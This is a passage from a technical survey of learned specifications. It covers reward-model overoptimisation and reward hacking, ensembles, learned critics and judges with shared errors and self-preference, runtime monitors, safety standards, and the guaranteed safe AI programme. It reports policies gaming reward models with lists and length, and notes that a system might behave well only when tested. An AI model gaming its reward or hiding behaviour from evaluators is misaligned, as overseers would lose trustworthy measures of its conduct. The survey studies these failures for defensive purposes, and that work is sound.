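The chi-squared divergence χ² equals C − 1, where C is now calculated over all the situations and actions that the new policy visits. Guaranteeing a gain under the theorem can require a very high correlation. If scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-100 raises the proxy by about 2.5 standard deviations and has a χ² of about 49. A correlation of 0.9 then guarantees no gain, because the subtracted term, 3.1, exceeds the increase in the proxy. With a correlation of 0.95, the subtracted term falls to 2.2 and the guaranteed gain is 0.33.

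The theorem suggests penalising χ² instead of the KL divergence between actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
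| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Insulin dosing shows why the usual penalty can fail. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less at each step. Each action stays close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the situations the policy reaches captures this drift. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later steps, which may be why the two penalties differ less there. The figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

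### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed and turning each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, so this test did not reveal how much they differed. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

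Ensembles did improve on single reward models. On a summarisation task with the largest reward models, summaries selected by a single model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a still larger reward model. Ensembles of five reached 87.3% when the models shared their pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately.

Ensembles of reward models did not remove errors that all members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%, although lists were about as common among the answers people rejected as among those they preferred. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble gave high scores to these features, so their agreement did not indicate quality.

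The earlier *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no overoptimisation in best-of-n when the ensemble used its lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. In reinforcement learning, the same methods prevented overoptimisation when combined with a small KL penalty. However, the labels in that study came from a gold model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for specific undesirable behaviours.

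Theory supports both findings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that its members' average score would produce, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for m members. This is the policy that the true reward would produce if the members' errors average out to zero, but if they share a bias, it is the policy for the biased reward, however many members there are. Knight and Leveson's programmers made some mistakes in common despite working separately, and reward models built on the same pretrained network should be even more likely to share errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than one evaluator on school mathematics problems, but after long training the reward still rose while the share of correct answers fell.

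### Where mitigation works

The most dependable remedy is to limit optimisation, and best-of-n makes this easy because n is a single number. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) shows that the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. The paper states this for any true reward, but the result requires average quality to change direction at most once as the proxy score rises. If quality rises, falls and rises again, the true reward can change direction twice as n grows. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, needs true scores for a sample of answers to search for the best n.

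Huang and colleagues change the selection rule so that it stops favouring extreme scores beyond a certain point. They prove that their method, unlike best-of-n, does not get worse as the number of sampled answers, n, grows, and experiments on mathematics problems gave the same result. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n comes close to the highest score possible for a given KL divergence and scores well above three common training methods, but at large divergences this took almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

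Another approach repairs the reward model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a policy to find answers that are poor and unlike the training data but still get high scores, then add these answers to the reward model's training data. This is the closest that reward learning comes to a verifier's search for counterexamples. The search exposed weaknesses even in a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and policies trained with the repaired reward models improved more steadily. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that policies trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less and gave answers that an AI judge preferred. Unlike a verifier, adversarial search cannot show that no overrated answers remain. It also needs some evidence, other than the reward model's score, that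 an answer is poor.

Developers can also monitor for reward hacking during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that hacked answers appear as outliers in the internal features of a specially trained reward model. Developers can use this signal to stop a run before the policy has drifted far, although it could miss wrong answers that look ordinary.

These methods work best against errors that make the reward model disagree with its own source of labels, and help much less when the standard itself is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward came from models that checked answers against written lists of criteria. With stronger checkers, answers got credit for far fewer criteria they didn't meet. But where the lists omitted important kinds of failure, judges who used the lists preferred the trained policy,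 while judges without them preferred the original model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that judges without the lists preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, even with a strong checker.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the extreme case of a very capable system that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong objective in a complex environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, the outcome tends to be catastrophic, even though random or simple behaviour would be safe. Within their model, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

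## Learned critics and judges

A reward model scores an answer without giving a reason. Developers increasingly use a language model instead, because it can apply written instructions and explain what is wrong with an answer. This learned critic can filter answers before users see them, select training data or rate other models. It takes the place of a definition of a good answer, much as g takes the place of a definition of a stop sign. As with g, the most harmful error is to miss a fault.

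### What each form of critic relies on

A grader reads a finished answer and outputs a verdict or a score. If it has a reference answer, it only needs to check whether the two answers are equivalent. Without one, it has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept wrong answers that it would also have produced.

Other critics write out the particular faults they find. For example, a critic may write that a program crashes when its input is an empty list, and a programmer can check this by running the program. Like a verifier's counterexample, such a critique is useful even to someone who doesn't trust its source. A critique that reports no faults is more like a "holds" verdict from an unsound verifier, because the critic may have missed some.

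A step-by-step verifier checks each line of a solution. It can locate a mistake, and it can reject a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. But it relies on each step being checkable on its own, so it can miss a case that the solution leaves out. The chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution also grows with the number of steps. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct solution with 20 steps passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the verifier rejects about a third of such solutions.

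Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish proof checkers, which accept only correct proofs, from imperfect verifiers, which sometimes accept a wrong answer. Language-model judges are imperfect verifiers, and so are unit tests, which check a program's outputs on only a few chosen inputs.

### A limit that more samples cannot raise

Suppose a language model answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time. A critic accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer the critic accepts. Out of 100 answers, the critic accepts all 20 right ones and 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so 20 of the 24 accepted answers, or 83%, are right.

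Drawing more samples does not change this figure. It only makes it more likely that the critic accepts something, which happens 24% of the time with one sample and 94% of the time with ten. An accepted answer has the same one-in-six chance of being wrong whether it came first or fiftieth. In general, if the model is right with probability p, and the critic accepts a fraction a of right answers and b of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

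ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

To raise this share to 99% in the example, b would have to fall from 5% to 0.25%. The share also depends heavily on how often the model that writes the answers is right. With the same critic, 99% of accepted answers are right if the model is right 80% of the time, but only 29% are if the model is right 2% of the time. The critic's error rate alone therefore doesn't show how far to trust the answers it accepts.

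Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongly rejected answers less of a problem because the model can always try again. That is true of a proof checker, but if a critic also accepts some wrong answers, rejecting right ones lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example, a critic that rejected half of the right answers would reduce that share from 83% to 71%.

### Hard tasks and accepted mistakes

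Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit on two collections of short programming tasks. The few unit tests that come with each task served as the critic. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed every test in an extended version of the collection, which adds many more. Among programs that passed the unit tests, a larger share of those written by weaker models failed the extended tests. Some of these models were less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was with one.

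One task asks for a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Tests that omit a kind of input can miss errors on it, just as verification with an image generator can miss errors on images the generator cannot produce. Stroebl and colleagues found that much of the difference between models came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

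Extra attempts did not affect accuracy in the example with one question, but they can reduce it across many tasks. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on half of the tasks and 1% of the time on the other half, with the same critic as before. After one attempt at each task, 87% of the accepted answers are right, because nearly all of them come from easy tasks. After 50 attempts, the critic has accepted an answer to almost every task, and only 57% are right, because most of the accepted answers to hard tasks are wrong. The experiments showed the same pattern, with the share of wrong answers rising steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and much more slowly for some other models. The researchers could not explain this difference.

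Whether to keep trying depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right answer a value of 1 and tried several penalties for accepting a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. In the one-question example, the same penalty makes an accepted answer worth 5/6 − 4 × 1/6 = 1/6 on average, so the system is still worth using. With a penalty of 8, the average is −1/2, and it is better not to answer.

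The same errors enter training data when developers use a critic to select examples. In the one-question example, one in six selected answers would teach the model something false. Developers may not notice these errors if they use the same tests to select programs and to evaluate the result, because every selected program passes. Stroebl and colleagues could see the gap only because they had the extended tests.

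### Critics that make the same mistakes

Adding a second critic helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If the second critic also accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both accept only 0.25% of wrong answers, and 99% of the answers that pass both are right. But if the second critic accepts half of the wrong answers that passed the first, only 91% of the answers that pass both are right.

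Knight and Leveson found that even programmers who work separately make some of the same mistakes. To measure how far language models do so, researchers have to allow for agreement by chance. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will be both right or both wrong on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated. An existing measure, error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond that level:

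k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The second model then fails on 55% of the questions that the first gets wrong, instead of the 10% expected if their errors were independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

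They then had nine language models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions, without reference answers. The researchers measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy also raised the marks and explains some of this correlation. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

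In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated the worse of two models higher. It accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small model was right on 41% of the multiple-choice questions and Llama on 51%.

Goel and colleagues compare judges that give higher scores to similar models to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes could raise these scores without any favouritism, because a judge without a reference answer will accept wrong answers that match its own errors. If so, choosing a judge from another company helps only if the judge and the model it scores fail on different questions.

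These judges were open models from 2024, and newer ones are far more accurate. However, Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend has continued, a second critic now makes fewer mistakes but shares a larger fraction of them with the first.

Current models still share errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One problem requires adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Without internet access, agents built on models from three different companies all computed lengths when they should have computed areas. With internet access, two of the three agents copied formulas from the published paper that are valid only in five dimensions. A critic prone to the same mistakes could easily have approved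 these solutions.

Differences between models are useful in training too. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the stronger model in each pair on answers labelled by the weaker one. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two differed more, probably because each had knowledge that the other lacked.

### Where checking is easier than producing

The case for critics is strongest where checking an answer takes much less skill than producing it. A proof in Lean is the extreme example. The kernel should accept no wrong proofs, so b is zero and every accepted proof is valid, however rarely the model finds one. Drawing more samples then raises the chance of finding a valid proof without adding any risk of accepting a wrong one.

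A bug in code is often easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, but ruling out bugs is harder. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) was an early test of whether models can help find them. The researchers used code with deliberately inserted bugs, so they knew what a reviewer ought to find. They compared human contractors with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a version trained to write critiques. Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who compared the critiques also clearly preferred CriticGPT's to those written by people.

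The contractors were not the best possible reviewers, because they had some experience with Python but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge that a task required. The comparison was still relevant to practice, because they were typical of the people whose judgements OpenAI used for ChatGPT. They made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help, and took a median of 50 minutes per task.

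A critic should be judged on its false alarms as well as on the number of bugs it catches. A critic that objected to every line would catch every bug, but a reviewer would waste hours on the false alarms. Bugs inserted for a test may also be easier to find than the ones programmers make by accident. But a false alarm about code does limited harm if the reviewer can run the program and see that it works. Bugs that both the critic and the reviewer miss are more serious.

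### Mistakes in the answer key

The physics problems that Chandra and colleagues collected are also much easier to check than to solve. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day, but the answer is a number that nobody could guess. Many of the original results were formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways. The researchers therefore gave the agents a numerical value for every quantity in the formula and compared the final numbers. They decided against having a language model judge whether two formulas match, because the judge would add errors of its own.

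Human experts still wrote the answer key. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to fail several problems that it had solved. Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had contributed these problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The corrected solutions agreed with Astra's in every case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a key to 50 problems contains 4 mistakes. If a weak model gets 25 problems wrong, nearly all its disagreements with the key are errors by the model. If a strong model gets only one problem wrong, and the key is right on that problem, the model disagrees with the key five times, and four of those disagreements are mistakes in the key. It would score 90% when its true accuracy is 98%. Such a key could also rank two strong models in the wrong order, and training against it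 would penalise right answers.

A review that starts from disagreements also cannot find problems on which the expert and the agent made the same mistake, as when both f and g miss a stop sign. Such shared mistakes should be rare when the answer is a number that is hard to guess, but they are possible, especially since some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

Even so, the episode shows a learned system making people more accurate. The experts improved their solutions without having to trust Astra. Its answers gave them a reason to recheck their work, and they could then find the errors with their own methods.

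### Judgements without a checkable answer

Experts cannot check by calculation which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can recognise the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each question's proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

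The researchers' first ratings were almost useless as a standard. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, but among ratings that researchers gave with strong confidence after a discussion, agreement with the other pair rose to 68%.

Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of such confident ratings in which the same researcher had rated the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, each labeled with that one researcher's preference. To estimate how well a human expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. These scores agreed with 77% of the labels. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

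Frontier models agreed with 41% to 60% of the labels. Claude Fable 5 did best, improving from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. With only 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so almost all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

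The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas each model judged alone. The figure also covers only pairs about which one researcher was very sure, and people would agree less on ordinary pairs.

But the models also made errors unrelated to research. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how neatly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that fit to the question had driven their choice 42% of the time. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were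 only 18 pairs.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of these 18, which is worse than guessing. It seems to have consistently applied a superficial criterion, which is more dangerous than random error once anyone optimises against the judge. A model trained to score well with it would learn to write proposals that fit the question more closely, whether or not they were better research.

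A higher score on TASTE would not necessarily mean better judgement either. Some models did better after seeing examples of the researchers' preferences. Their explanations show that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which would not help them judge a proposal for anyone else.

More data would at least reduce the statistical uncertainty. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) have built a much larger test, also called *SoundnessBench* but unrelated to the benchmark for verifiers. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Like the labels in TASTE, these scores record what experts thought of an idea, so a critic that matched them perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes the experts shared.

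## Who checks the learned specification

The reviewers' scores are the standard for these critics, but nobody has checked the scores against anything better. Every learned specification has this problem. Engineers who verify f against the stop-sign detector g need evidence that g is right. They could train another detector to check g, but that detector would need checking too, and so on. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their work on operating domains because a detector that monitors a domain would need a domain of its own.

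The regress is harmless if it ends at something people can accept without yet another model. It can end with measurements on held-out data, a model simple enough for people to read, an assumption that engineers state openly and monitor during operation, or an institution that takes responsibility for the specification. Each has drawbacks, and engineers will usually need to combine several.

Engineers can sometimes avoid part of the problem by stating a requirement for the whole system instead of one of its parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can be easier. "The car must not hit anything" needs only the positions and sizes of objects, whereas "the camera network must detect every pedestrian" needs a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. But the proof then has to cover the road, the car and the camera, so the learned part is in the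 model of perception instead of the property.

### Held-out data and their labels

A test on held-out photographs compares g with labels that people wrote, and people overlook some of the signs that detectors overlook. Suppose that 10,000 photographs show a stop sign and g misses 100 of them, or 1%. The labellers also miss 60 of those 100 signs because they are half hidden, and label the photographs "no sign". The test counts g as correct on those 60 and records 40 misses among 9,940 labelled signs, a rate of 0.4%. Collecting more photographs with the same labellers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

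Engineers can reduce this error by taking the labels from a different source. They can put up a sign themselves and photograph it in fog, or use a surveyed map of where the signs stand. This costs more than labelling photographs, but the labels no longer depend on anyone recognising the sign in the image.

A learned specification of preferences cannot be checked against an independent reference such as a surveyed map. Dalrymple and colleagues write that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, are consistent with more than one reward function. Reward functions that fit all the data equally well can still recommend different actions in situations the data do not cover, and testing them on held-out data of the same kind cannot show which one is right.

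### Criteria for a learned set of inputs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, give two formal criteria for a learned set of inputs. Their data are pairs (x, x̃), such as two photographs of the same room in different light. A generator G takes x and latent variables z, and produces a changed version of x. The learned set contains every version that G can produce while the length of z stays within a radius ε:

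S(x) = {G(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The *necessary subset* property requires S(x) to contain an image within a small distance δ of x̃. Engineers test it by searching for the z that brings G(z, x) closest to x̃. The *sufficient likelihood* property requires the real change to be probable as well as possible, so it sets a minimum for the average probability density that the model gives x̃ over random values of z. Engineers estimate this average by sampling z.

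The second criterion detects overly broad specifications, which the first one allows. A set containing every possible pixel array satisfies the necessary subset property but is useless as a specification. A generator that spread its output over all those arrays would fail the sufficient likelihood test because it would give almost no probability to any real photograph.

Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained conditional variational autoencoder has both properties. This model is a generator trained together with an encoder, which finds latent values for each pair. To see the core of the argument, suppose that the squared error between G(z, x) and x̃ averages 0.009 when z follows a normal distribution, and that a ball of radius r holds 90% of that distribution. Some z in the ball must then have an error of at most 0.009/0.9 = 0.01, because if every z in the ball had a larger error, the ball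 alone would push the average above 0.009. The full theorem uses a somewhat larger radius because the encoder uses x̃ to choose z, whereas the set has to be defined from x alone.

The theorem applies to pairs on which training has succeeded, so the properties have to be measured on new pairs. On test images, the average error of the best match was 0.005 for 12 kinds of image corruption, such as fog and blur, and 0.006 for changes in lighting. With random latent values, the averages were 0.029 and 0.049.

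These results do not guarantee coverage. Both properties concern one observed pair at a time, and the average can be low even when the set misses a few pairs badly. To bound the coverage error, engineers would have to count how many new, independent pairs exceed a chosen δ. As with a fitted operating domain, the measurements also provide no information about conditions missing from the data.

The developer also chooses the radius, and can get a better result by choosing a smaller one. For the corruptions, Wong and Kolter tested classifiers at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the latent encodings. Even the largest radius leaves out a quarter of the encodings, though another z inside the ball may produce a similar image. Their most robust classifier's accuracy under attack was 72.1% at the smallest radius, 66.1% at the middle one and 55.6% at the largest.

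### Models that people can read

An engineer can read a written assumption and object to it, but written assumptions are usually less accurate, especially when they concern people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and very accurate. They suggest that the model should instead list what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should check every possibility.

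For example, a model could include the rule that a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If a car needs two seconds to stop, it has to allow for anyone within 6 metres of its path. An engineer who reads this rule can point out that runners move at 5 metres per second, which extends the distance to 10 metres. The corrected model is safer, but on a street with busy pavements the car would hardly move. A learned model of pedestrians would let the car drive at a normal speed, but nobody could check that model by reading it, so the engineer would have to trust its predictions.

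### Monitors for the assumptions of a proof

Engineers who cannot show in advance that an assumption always holds can check it while the system runs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for systems whose proofs rest on several assumptions. A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, given recent observations. The method combines these estimates into a single measure of confidence that the proof applies.

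The estimates have to be calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds 90% of the time when its monitor outputs 0.9. Overconfidence is the dangerous error, because the system carries on when it should stop. If a proof needs two assumptions and their monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives 0.72.

The proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that the assumptions hold. A monitor that overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most e therefore overestimates the probability of safety by at most e. It may also underestimate the probability of safety and raise false alarms, which are rare only if broken assumptions usually lead to failure.

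Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps. The proof for the car assumed a suitable starting position, suitable sensor noise and the gentler of two possible slopes. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins could jam in about a third of the runs. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%, so the assumptions were closely related to safety.

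The researchers measured how often a monitor gives a higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting or current state | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Monitor of the model of motion and sensors | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Product of the two | 0.784 | 0.821 |

Combining the monitors helped, but the result was still overconfident. When the researchers grouped the outputs into ten bands, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in its worst band, in both systems. Recalibrating the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence removed the problem for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the car. One of the car's monitors became more cautious on average, but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%, which is when an operator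 would be most inclined to trust it. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

A monitor can also fail because its assumptions are related. Suppose each of two assumptions holds 90% of the time, and they always fail together. If the proof needs both, multiplying their probabilities gives 81%, which is too cautious because the true figure is 90%. But if the proof needs only one of them, as with two redundant sensors, treating them as independent gives 99% when the true figure is still 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues warn about assumptions that share a cause of failure, and the warning matters most for this kind of redundancy.

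Monitors also take time to detect a problem. The underwater vehicle's controller acted once every two seconds, and one monitor compared the last four observations with the model, so a jammed fin could go unnoticed for several seconds. By then, an alarm helps only if the vehicle can still do something safe.

The calibration also depends on data. Ruchkin and colleagues tuned and tested their monitors on random halves of the same collection, and a current stronger than any in that collection could make the confidences wrong. Their longer-term goals include monitoring the assumptions of other monitors, which would add another step to the regress. Monitors are still useful because they might reveal a false assumption before it causes an accident.

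### Regulators and standards

An institution can vouch for a specification by supplying it. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish specification networks as minimum standards for safety-critical systems, and that testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could use them in certification. A manufacturer could then no longer choose a specification network, such as a stop-sign detector, that makes its own system easy to verify.

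But every manufacturer would rely on the same detector, and any kind of sign it missed would go unchecked in every car. Manufacturers could also train their networks against a published detector until they passed. A regulator could keep its detector secret and run the verifier itself, although each counterexample it returned would reveal something about the detector. The regulator would also need evidence that the detector works, so its authority does not remove the need to check the specification. But it can add data that no single company has, such as accident reports from the whole industry, and it can be held responsible.

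Existing guidance mostly asks developers to justify a specification of their own. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group that included Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, lists specifiability and data representativeness among seven main challenges for certification. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea of an operating domain to every AI-based system and, by extension, to each machine-learning component. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to show that their data are complete and representative for that domain. This check is much weaker if the applicant fitted the domain to the same data.

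ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part is broken, for example when a working camera cannot see through fog. It calls for manufacturers to look for unknown hazardous scenarios and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe in its operating domain. It also calls for an independent assessment of that case. Under both standards, the regress ends with people making a judgement and giving their reasons, and neither standard proves that a learned specification is correct.

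### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from single networks to powerful AI systems that act in the world. They argue that tests cannot give enough assurance for such systems, partly because a system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes what would happen after each output of the AI system. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The world model should cover every future effect that matters for safety, and over-approximate those effects where feasible.

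The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by scientists |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited, even if machine learning helped to produce them |
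| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The learned video simulators that robotics researchers use are at level 1. A similar scale for safety specifications runs from 0 to 7. Most learned critics are at level 2, where a black-box AI system interprets a written rule. A logical formula that contains neural networks, such as the stop-sign rule, is at level 4.

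The higher levels are much harder to reach. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent learns a predictive model and builds a simpler symbolic model alongside it. A verifier works on the symbolic model, and researchers measure how far that model departs from reality.

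### Many theories instead of one

A learned world model can be confidently wrong in a new situation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a Bayesian remedy, which Yoshua Bengio, one of their number, has developed further. Instead of fitting one model, the system assigns a probability to each theory T in the light of the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T).

Suppose two theories fit the data. One has a probability of 0.98 and predicts that an action causes harm in one case in a thousand. The other has a probability of 0.02 and predicts harm in half of all cases. The average risk is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the estimate from the more probable theory alone. A system that considers both theories can refuse the action or wait for more data.

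The calculation is rarely feasible for all possible theories, so the proposal is to train a neural network that produces theories in proportion to their probability. With more training, the network should approach the correct proportions, but at any given moment it may be missing an important theory, just as a generator may never draw the dashes of a centreline. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, concedes that for this reason a proof of eventual convergence does not make a particular estimate trustworthy. The method also fails if the system cannot express the true theory.

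Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model. As in the simulation lemma, these errors build up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To reach 99% over 10,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. Showing this by measurement, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million independent observations without an error, so the proof still depends on a very large amount of held-out data.

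They also reply more generally to the objection that the world is too complex to model. An AI system that could reliably carry out a dangerous plan would need an accurate model of the world, so if such systems are possible, accurate models should be too. This gives some reason for hope, but a plan needs accurate predictions only along one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The accurate model could also be in the weights of a network that nobody can read.

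### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the programme will not produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. His main example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers had formally verified that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the other 80%.

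Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require a simulation of the whole body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would need detailed data about the body's initial state.

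*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a safe model can be much less detailed. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. For viruses, the essay proposes checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. Like most over-approximations, this test would wrongly reject some safe cases, including some useful gene therapies.

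This answers the demand for a complete simulation, but it leaves two gaps. A test of whether a virus can enter a cell would not detect harmful DNA inserted directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, a possibility Dickson mentions. The test also needs reliable predictions of how proteins interact. These would probably come from a trained network, in which case the proof would again rest on a learned specification. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers the biology needed for such proofs far beyond current science.

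Some of the dispute is about what "guarantee" means. Dickson thinks most advocates mean a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal allows probabilistic specifications, so it can also produce an upper bound on the risk. Dickson is right that a bound of 1% on the chance of making a dangerous pathogen would reassure few people, but a bound of one in a billion would be valuable if the world model could be trusted that far.

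Another critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but a proof relative to a world model holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring can detect signs that it isn't.

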